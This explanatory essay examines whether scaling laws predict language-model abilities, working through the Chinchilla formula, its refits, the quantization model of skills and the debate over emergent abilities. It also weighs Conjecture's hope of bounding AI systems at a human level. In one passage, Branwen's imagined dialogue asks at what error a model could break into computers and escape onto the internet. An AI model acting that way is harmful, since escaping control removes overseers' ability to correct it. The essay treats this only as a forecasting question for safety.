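# Can understanding an AI system cap its abilities at a human level, and why do scaling laws not foretell new abilities?

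## What is a scaling law, and what does it mean to bound an AI system?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts an AI model's error from its size, the amount of data it trains on and the computation used in training. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use these formulas to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Error falls regularly with scale, but it is disputed whether the curves forecast AI progress in general. The dispute matters for safety because a developer who cannot foresee what the next model can do has little chance to prepare for it.

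In a February 2023 research proposal, the AI company Conjecture claimed that power laws, the form most scaling laws take, "don't tell us anything about what capabilities will emerge" in a larger model. It also claimed that engineers who understood what they were building far better could "predictively bound" a system's abilities to a human-like range, so that it would not go from harmless to dangerous unnoticed. Conjecture planned to gain that understanding by building AI from comprehensible parts that reason as people do, an approach it called cognitive emulation.

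The two claims are independent. Power laws might be useless for predicting a system's abilities even if nobody can bound those abilities, and a system might have a provable ceiling even if nobody could predict which abilities it would acquire below it. Conjecture stated the claim about power laws without qualification but described bounding abilities as a hope.

### How a language model learns, and what loss measures

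A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Programmers don't enter facts such as "apples grow on trees" (an example from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University). Developers specify how the model learns and find out afterwards what it can do.

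Loss is the average error of these predictions. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. The loss is zero if the model was completely certain of that token, 0.69 if it gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) averages this loss over all the tokens in a passage, as does most later work. An average loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 per cent, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely candidates. Loss on real text cannot fall to zero, because many words could reasonably follow a phrase like "she ordered a", and no amount of training will settle which one the writer chose.

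Pretraining prepares a model only to continue text. Some developers release models in this state, such as Delphi, an open model from 2026 whose model card lists the lack of instruction tuning and safety training among its limitations (FriendliAI, *About Delphi*). Commercial models go through a second stage, post-training, which now consists largely of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a good result. A growing share of recent improvement comes from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment of that year. The classic scaling laws describe only pretraining, so they leave out a stage that matters more now than it did when researchers first fitted them.

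Researchers test what a model can do by giving it downstream tasks, which are tasks other than predicting the next token. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule. Many papers use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on it, and human experts average about 90 per cent.

### The formula, worked through once

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

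L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text itself is partly unpredictable, and it stays however large the model grows. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training it for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. A and B set the size of these added losses, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, so doubling the parameters cuts the first added loss by about a fifth, and doubling the data cuts the second by slightly less.

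They then built a model to test their conclusions: Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Put into the formula, these figures give

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The computation that training takes is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, here about 6 × 10^23. Suppose a developer has ten times as much and splits the increase evenly, so that parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten. The model then has about 221 billion parameters, it trains on about 4.4 trillion tokens, and its loss is

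1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

Using ten times as much compute lowered the loss by 0.07 and raised the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token from about 14.4 to 15.5 per cent. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only 0.05.

The formula has no term for specific abilities such as arithmetic, programming or persuasion. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 could in principle come from slightly better predictions everywhere or from much better predictions in a few places. Chinchilla's gains over Gopher, an earlier model, were uneven. Gopher took about the same computation to train but had 280 billion parameters and saw only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99, about 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's. The average score on MMLU was 60.0 per cent for Gopher and 67.6 for Chinchilla, but Chinchilla scored almost eighteen points higher in conceptual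 physics and five points lower in college mathematics. A drop on one small examination may be noise, but nobody could have predicted either change from a 0.06 difference in loss.

Still, "anything" is too strong in Conjecture's claim. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in only four. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) plotted scores on several simple tests against loss for two network designs trained on the same data, and the points fell on a common trend. So when the data is held fixed, loss and ability move together. The scaling law doesn't include the conversion from loss to ability, which researchers have to measure separately for each task. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in ability.

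### How reliable the fits are

The constants in the worked example need correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published figure and refitted the formula. The printed constants fitted the data poorly for two reasons. Rounding the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 13 per cent at a typical dataset size. The original team also later confirmed that it had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best fit.

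| Constants | E | A | B | a | b | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| The same fit, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

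The two fits predict losses within a few hundredths of each other, but their constants differ a great deal. B is five times as large in the new fit, with a standard error of about 1,300. The floor E rises from 1.69 to 1.82, so Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.16 above the floor instead of 0.25. Although the two fits look alike over the range of the data, they give quite different estimates of how much improvement remains before pretraining reaches the limit of predictable text.

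Developers use the formula mainly to divide a fixed budget between size and data. Write C for the computation, replace D by C/(6N), and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The best division then satisfies

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

and the best N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, that exponent is one half, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. The near-equality of the two exponents is what makes a constant ratio of tokens to parameters work at every budget, as the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) makes plain. For Chinchilla, the printed constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, so by its makers' own formula the model had seen too little text. The refitted constants give 0.028 on both sides. They agree with the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used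 in practice, a figure they had reached by two other methods.

Kaplan and colleagues had arrived at a different rule. In their fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times the data. Developers followed this rule for two years. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's results then persuaded most developers that these models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

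Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams to how computation was counted and to training settings that put small models at a disadvantage. They did more than 900 training runs, starting with an imitation of the 2020 set-up. On one of their two datasets, the imitation gave an exponent of 0.86, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before a correction for batch size, the amount of text the algorithm processes between adjustments. Counting the computation in the network's last layer, which the 2020 work had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase in which the algorithm takes deliberately small steps, lowered it to 0.60. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the schedule by which the steps shrink again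 towards the end of a run, but correcting that schedule lowered the exponent only to 0.57. When Porian and colleagues dropped the schedule and tuned the batch size and other settings for each model size, they got 0.52, and 0.50 on their second dataset.

Lourie and colleagues have since measured how much such settings matter. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. They varied the number of configurations (combinations of settings such as step size and batch size) that they tried at each size before keeping the best. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible, and with 16 the points were still too noisy to fit. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated weakly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of configurations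 came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A small experiment that finds no regularity may therefore be evidence only of poor tuning.

Even with good tuning, long extrapolations are uncertain. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of their own runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because each sample gave a different floor. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of runs from the literature and searched for every version of the formula that fits the data at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When extended to 300 times the largest computation in the data, the most and least optimistic versions differ by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. This matters less for predicting the loss itself, because the curve is so flat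 that tenfold computation lowered the loss by only 0.07 in the worked example. But even a factor of 14 is a very large difference for a company deciding whether to pay for a run.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula fits the data it was built on well but predicts much larger runs badly, with the error growing as the gap in computation widens. Predictions over shorter distances have been good. *InfoLaw* (2026), which adds the quality and repetition of the data to the formula, predicted losses for unseen data mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15 per cent and a worst error of 0.96 per cent. On a loss of 1.9, the average error would be about 0.003, far less than the improvement from a tenfold increase in computation. Long extrapolations can also succeed, as the Delphi developers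 report in their own 2026 write-up, "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit". But success on one family of models does not show that the small runs were enough to determine the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, sets a sensible standard, which is to judge a scaling law by its predictions for runs left out of the fit, at the scale where somebody has to make a decision.

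### Forecasting, detecting and bounding

Even a perfect scaling law for loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. People discussing a model's abilities often confuse three kinds of statement. The ability to find exploitable flaws in software can illustrate the differences.

A forecast is a claim about a model that does not exist yet, such as "with ten times the computation, our next model will find half the flaws in this test set." Results can later confirm or refute it. A scaling law is a forecast of loss. Forecasting ability from it means converting loss to a test score, which introduces further errors. It also requires a suitable test because, as CSET points out, nobody can predict an ability that nobody thought to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that how models gain new abilities is often difficult to predict, even for their developers.

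Detection means showing that a finished model has a particular ability, such as finding flaws of a certain kind. One clear success is enough to show this, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the result depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring an ability out. CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to work step by step. This can make a model much better at mathematics without changing its parameters, so a tester who had not thought of it would have scored the same model too low. Conjecture similarly observed that many of GPT-3's abilities were discovered long after its release. Detection can also be slow. Almost a year passed after the release of GPT-4 before researchers had designed and run trials of whether such models help people plan biological attacks,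 and those trials had limitations.

A bound is a claim about every possible attempt, including those nobody has made. An example is the claim that no user, with any prompt, a given set of tools and a given amount of further training, can get the model to find a certain kind of flaw. A thousand failed attempts may make this more plausible, but they do not prove it. A proof needs an argument from something known about the system, such as how it works inside or what resources it lacks. A forecast with narrow error bars does not provide such an argument, because it describes how a model will probably score on a given test, not the most that anyone could get out of it. Even a proof that a program cannot exceed some level leaves open which abilities it has below that level.

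Conjecture's remark about power laws is about forecasting what a system can do, whereas its hope for human-like systems depends on bounding it. That bound is demanding because it must cover a whole range of abilities at once and hold while people use the system for real work. How useful such a bound is depends largely on the conditions under which it holds. For example, a ceiling on mathematical ability that held only for plain questions would have failed the first time someone asked the model to think step by step.

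## Why does a smooth loss curve not say which abilities come next?

A scaling law takes in model size, data and computation and predicts a single number, the model's loss. Before Conjecture, the writer Gwern Branwen had already complained that this number doesn't show what a model can do, in a late 2021 online thread called *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*. Another participant had plotted past results on Penn Treebank, a standard text-prediction test, and argued that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Branwen answered with an imagined dialogue between a questioner and a forecaster. The questioner asks at what error a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet, at what size models start to learn new tasks from a few examples, and what comes next, now that models of around 100 billion parameters have turned out to be good at programming.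 The forecaster can extend the line on the plot but can't answer these questions or explain what the analysis reveals about safety or the economy.

Even if the loss curve is correct, we have no way to convert error into ability. Branwen measured error in bits per character, which is loss calculated with base-2 logarithms and averaged over characters instead of tokens. Branwen wrote that we can't tell from the number 0.80 why a model at that level should be useful when one at 0.90 is mostly useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, added that someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could mark where on the curve each ability appears, and then use the curve to predict them all. We have watched AI develop only once, so we can mark only the abilities that appeared at levels of loss models have already reached.

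One objector in the thread called the dialogue a straw man, because forecasters usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about. Another pointed to a Google chatbot whose answers people rated as more sensible and specific as its prediction error fell, almost in proportion. These are fair points about tasks that somebody already measures and on which models already make some progress, but they help much less with an ability that every model so far lacks. Branwen then asked whether anyone in 2018 had predicted the sizes at which the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 would appear. The participant with the plot knew of nobody, but replied that this was a far more specific question than whether models would reach GPT-3's measured level of performance. That reply seems right to me only in separating the two questions, since a trend can be good evidence about the level of performance but poor evidence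 about which abilities will appear.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. The weak version holds that test error falls as a power law of computation, and the strong version adds that new cognitive abilities emerge unpredictably as the error falls. The weak version is easy to test, since it fails if the loss stops falling as computation grows, but it is of little interest unless loss is related to ability. People care more about the strong version, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue nobody can refute as it stands because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or at what scale. If a model ten times larger shows no new ability, a supporter can still expect one from the next larger model.

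Rushing and Gomez-Lavin connect the two versions with what they call the compression hypothesis, the idea that to predict text better, a model has to replace memorised patterns with compact descriptions of whatever produced the text. There is some evidence for this. For example, language models can form an internal picture of the board in the game Othello and use it to choose moves. But even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a better predictor has learned more about the world, not what it has learned. The charge of unfalsifiability depends partly on their definition of emergence, which includes unpredictability. A developer who named an ability and a model size in advance would be making a testable claim, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin urge researchers to register such predictions before running their experiments.

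### Rare skills barely move an average

Suppose a skill matters on one token in 100,000, and learning it cuts a model's loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The probability the model gives to the right token then rises from under 1 per cent to 37 per cent, which anyone who needed the skill would notice. But the average loss falls by only 0.00004. The typical error of the *InfoLaw* formula is about 0.003, some seventy times as large. Chinchilla's formula predicts that ten times the computation lowers the loss by 0.07. That drop could come from learning 1,750 such skills, or from guessing common words slightly better and learning none of them.

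Branwen had worked through a similar case in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, using the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that does not connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its error. The sentence has 73 characters, so understanding the pronoun lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character, even in a sentence chosen to contain one. Other mistakes add far less. Describing somebody in a story as alive and ten sentences later as dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

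The largest drops in loss come early in training, from learning things nobody would call intelligence. According to Branwen, a model that knows only how often letters and spaces occur has already cut its error from 8 bits per character to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits. People reach about 0.7, and Branwen argued that a model must learn most of what we mean by reasoning in the last stretch before that level, because it has already learned the easy regularities. But Branwen also acknowledged that a larger model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. The average loss could fall either way. Branwen extended the fitted curve to a thousand times GPT-3's computation, where the loss drops from 1.73 to 1.24, but answered "I don't know" to the question of what a model at that point would have learned.

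Researchers can partly undo the averaging once a training run is over. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model to add three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on individual examples. When they grouped examples whose losses fell at the same times, the groups corresponded to positions in the answer, such as units or tens. They then split each change in loss by the direction in which training had moved the model's parameters. This also revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which the individual loss curves had hidden because one example can depend on several skills. They found interpretable groups in English text too. But the method needs copies of the model saved during training, so it identifies skills the model has already learned and does not predict which will come next.

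### Many sudden steps can make a smooth curve

Kangaslahti and colleagues note that S-shaped curves that rise at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Branwen had guessed that the loss curve was made of hundreds or thousands of these S-shaped curves. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a mathematical model. It assumes that predicting text breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. In the model, networks learn the most useful skills first, and some skills help far more often than others. The kth most useful skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^-(a+1), where a is a positive constant.

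In the simplest case each token depends on one skill, and every skill saves the same amount of loss on each token that needs it. After a network has learned n skills, the loss it could still avoid is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

(n+1)^-(a+1) + (n+2)^-(a+1) + … ≈ n^-a / a

So the avoidable loss falls as a power law, n^-a, even though each skill is learned abruptly. With a = 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first skill accounts for 61 per cent of the avoidable loss, the second for 15 per cent and the third for 7 per cent.

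| Skills learned | Share of avoidable loss still left | Part of that remainder the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

Ten times as many skills leave about a tenth of the loss. By the thousandth skill the steps are far too small to see.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. Doubling the parameters then doubles the number of skills a model can hold, which halves the avoidable loss when a = 1. For data, they assume that learning a skill requires some minimum number of examples of it. When a = 1, the rarest skill on a list twice as long is a quarter as common, so learning the whole list takes four times as much text. In general, the exponent for size is a and the exponent for data is a/(a+1).

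This arithmetic doesn't depend on what the skills are. If the skill in place 5,000 were replaced with any other equally common skill, the curve would stay the same. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance: a skill that helps on one token in ten million could be finding flaws in software or remembering a small town's bus timetable. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. That might work for an ability somebody has already thought of, if they could count the passages where it helps and knew how many examples a network needs to learn it, but they couldn't get either number from the loss curve.

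### How well the quantization model holds up

The first test used artificial data. Michaud and colleagues built 500 small tasks and made some far more common than others. In each task, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Extra bits at the start of each string identified the task. The average loss fell smoothly as a power law, while the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped. The networks learned the common tasks first, roughly as predicted. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but Michaud and colleagues had designed the data to fit their assumptions.

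Results on real text were less tidy. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for seven models from the open Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the vocabulary tables. Across the six smaller models, average loss fell as N^-0.083, where N is the number of these parameters. The largest model did not fit the trend and was left out. If 0.083 is the value of a, real curves are much flatter than the worked case. Doubling the number of skills would remove less than 6 per cent of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss would take more than 4,000 times as many skills. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this by supposing that most tokens depend on several skills, though an explanation that fits both sharp and gradual curves is hard to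 refute. Some of the sharp drops may also be noise, because there was only one training run at each size.

Michaud and colleagues then looked for the skills in the smallest model. For 10,000 tokens that it predicted correctly and with confidence, they computed how a small change to each parameter would affect the prediction, and grouped tokens with similar patterns. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory implied that group size should fall with rank at a slope of -1.08, and they measured -1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The agreement is weak support for the theory, because a could be anything from 0.04 to 0.44, which means that doubling the skills could remove anywhere from 3 to 26 per cent of the avoidable loss.

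The quantization model's predicted exponents fit less well. The predicted data exponent, a/(a+1), is always smaller than the size exponent, a, so loss should fall more slowly with data than with size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, and proposes an alternative in which the two exponents are equal. In the Chinchilla fits, loss also falls faster with data than predicted. Hoffmann and colleagues' size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, but they reported 0.28. In the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the predicted data exponent is 0.26 and the fitted value is 0.37. Researchers still find the quantization model useful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain that a larger model gains less when fresh text runs short because reading the same text again does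 not add new rare skills.

Smooth curves do not require hidden steps, though. Michaud and colleagues call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their model and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how loss falls with data without referring to skills. They use two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context grows. Their formula has no adjustable parameters and closely matched the curves of models they trained on two collections of text. A smooth curve therefore neither implies sudden abilities nor rules them out. Cagnetta and colleagues'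 theory does not help predict the next ability either, because both of its inputs are averages over the language as a whole.

The order in which abilities appear may still be predictable from something other than loss. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to the first trillion tokens of training. They tested saved copies of each model on 91 small tasks and recorded when its accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order). Copying came first, then simple operations on words, then logic and basic world knowledge, and multi-step arithmetic came late. Models usually learned a combined task, such as turning "write" into "WRITING", after its components.

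This is the best evidence that there is some hope of predicting which abilities come next, since a developer can observe the order in finished models and expect a similar order in the next one. But the researchers chose simple tasks whose parts they knew, and the similarity disappeared when they defined an ability's arrival relative to each model's own best score. They could also predict how models would learn combined tasks left out of the analysis, but they excluded tasks on which scores hardly changed, mostly ones the models never learned. The result is better evidence about the order of known, learnable abilities than about abilities no model has yet shown.

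### What gets lost between likelihood and score

Even a forecaster who knew which test to watch would have trouble predicting scores on it. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the source of this difficulty for multiple-choice exams, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. They started with the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the right answer on a single question, which is like loss but for one question instead of a whole body of text. They then followed this quantity through each step of the scoring.

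The first step turns the logarithm back into a probability, which keeps the models in the same order. The next step divides the right answer's probability by the total for all the answers on offer. Accuracy then counts the question as correct if the right answer has the largest share. From the division onwards, the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer out of four. The model gets the question right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the wrong answers, but wrong if it all falls on one of them.

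A larger model can therefore become better at predicting the right answer and still lose the mark, as in this invented case:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Loss on the right answer | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong answers | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Right answer's share among the four | 0.40 | 0.42 |
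| Result | Right | Wrong |

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated, question by question, how closely the result tracked training computation across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation on about 90 per cent of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available answers, only 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high, and scoring by accuracy lowered the share further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Changing the scoring rule can smooth out some apparent jumps, but the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore the correlation lost in the division.

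Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the effects of probability moving between wrong answers need not cancel out over a long exam. Such a move changes the mark only if one of those answers was close to beating the right one, so gains and losses have no reason to balance. Knowing the average probability of wrong answers does not help much either, because the mark depends on the particular wrong answer competing with the right one in each question. Larger models tended to put more probability on both the right answer and the wrong ones, perhaps because they had learned what a plausible answer looks like. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

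A forecaster could try to fit a separate trend to every wrong answer to every question, but Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether such trends would extrapolate. Their results cover only multiple-choice questions and models of at most 13 billion parameters, and the total score could still be predictable even if the correlation on single questions is weak. They cite a finding by Gadre and colleagues that combining dozens of varied benchmarks gives clearer trends than single tasks do.

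### Is "anything" too strong?

Conjecture's claim holds up well on which abilities will emerge and when. The same loss curve fits many different lists of skills, rare skills affect it too little to be visible, and even the score on a known test can change differently from the likelihood behind it. The regular order that Liu and colleagues found qualifies the view that nobody can know what comes next, but they found it by testing models on tasks, and nobody could have inferred it from a loss curve.

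Loss is some guide to a model's overall ability, as Chinchilla's broad gains over Gopher showed. Gadre and colleagues found that combined scores rose more regularly with scale than individual ones. If the quantization model is roughly right, a model with lower loss has more skills, whichever skills those are. Even Branwen allowed that loss would show when a model had reached human level, though too late to serve as a warning.

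Conjecture's safety argument depends only on the narrower claim that a smooth loss curve does not show which specific abilities come next. A developer who knows that the next model will be better at most things still does not know whether it will be better at breaking into computers.

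## Are sudden jumps real, or produced by the way ability is scored?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples from published results. Typically, the score stays at the level of guessing while training computation grows many times over, then rises well above it within one or two model sizes.

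On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations. LaMDA, a Google model, rose above that level only at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

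A flat stretch in scores can mislead even experts. GPT-3 stayed at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Chinchilla also failed to beat chance. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design, later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 training operations.

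Flat scores give a forecaster no trend to extrapolate. If three models of increasing size score 25, 26 and 25 per cent on a four-option exam, the obvious prediction for the next one is about 25 per cent, whether it will gain the ability or no larger model ever will. The size at which an ability appears also varies between families of models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance and the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. A threshold measured on one family therefore can't be used to set a safe size for the next.

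### The case that scoring produces the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps are not real and result from the way researchers score the answers. They define emergence as a change that is both sharp and unpredictable. Schaeffer later led the study of why exam scores are hard to predict.

Their argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

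p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly too. But if an answer has L tokens and earns a point only when all of them are right, the chance of a point is p^L, assuming that mistakes are independent. This stays near zero until p is high and then climbs steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens, L × (1 − p), simply falls in line with the error on a single token.

The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. Here is a task with 20 steps, all of which have to succeed:

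| Reliability on one step | Expected failures in 20 steps | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of failed steps falls steadily as models improve, but the share of tasks completed stays near zero until per-step accuracy reaches 0.80, then rises from 1 to 82 per cent. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt. With 100 test cases, a model at 0.70 will most likely score zero, because it succeeds on average only once in about 1,250 cases.

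Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes are not independent. A system may also detect a failed step and repeat it. If it always detects failures and can try each step twice, the reliability of each step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and success on a 20-step task rises from 12 to 82 per cent, although the model is no better at any single attempt. A jump can therefore come from the software around a model as well as from the model's size.

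Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer, and performance improved steadily with size instead. When they generated more test problems, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance, and that accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

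They tested how general the effect was on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. They measured suddenness by dividing a model family's total gain by its typical gain from one size to the next. A family that scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60 per cent, from smallest model to largest, gets a value of 58, while the same total gain in equal steps gets 4. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of sudden gains. Exact string match, which gives a point only for a perfect answer, and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand.

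I find this count less persuasive than the arithmetic experiment. Exact match and multiple choice are such common ways to score a test that they would account for many of the cases even if scoring did not cause the jumps. The comparison that holds the task and the model fixed is better evidence. Several of LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the partial-credit Brier score. Some jumps may also be flukes, since 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families give 88,000 combinations to look through.

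Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. But when the researchers counted only the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that recognise handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got a point only for labelling every image in a sequence correctly.

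These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but not that every jump in language models arises this way. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they are not claiming emergent abilities are impossible in language models. Schaeffer was less careful in an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

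### A threshold that partial credit does not remove

Whether abilities emerge suddenly is still contested, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests checks that a claimed jump should survive, including replacing all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones and looking separately at questions of different difficulty.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried continuous scores in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their results on 12 tests with their loss. Most of the evidence comes from three long training runs, of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, which they tested about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved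 from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

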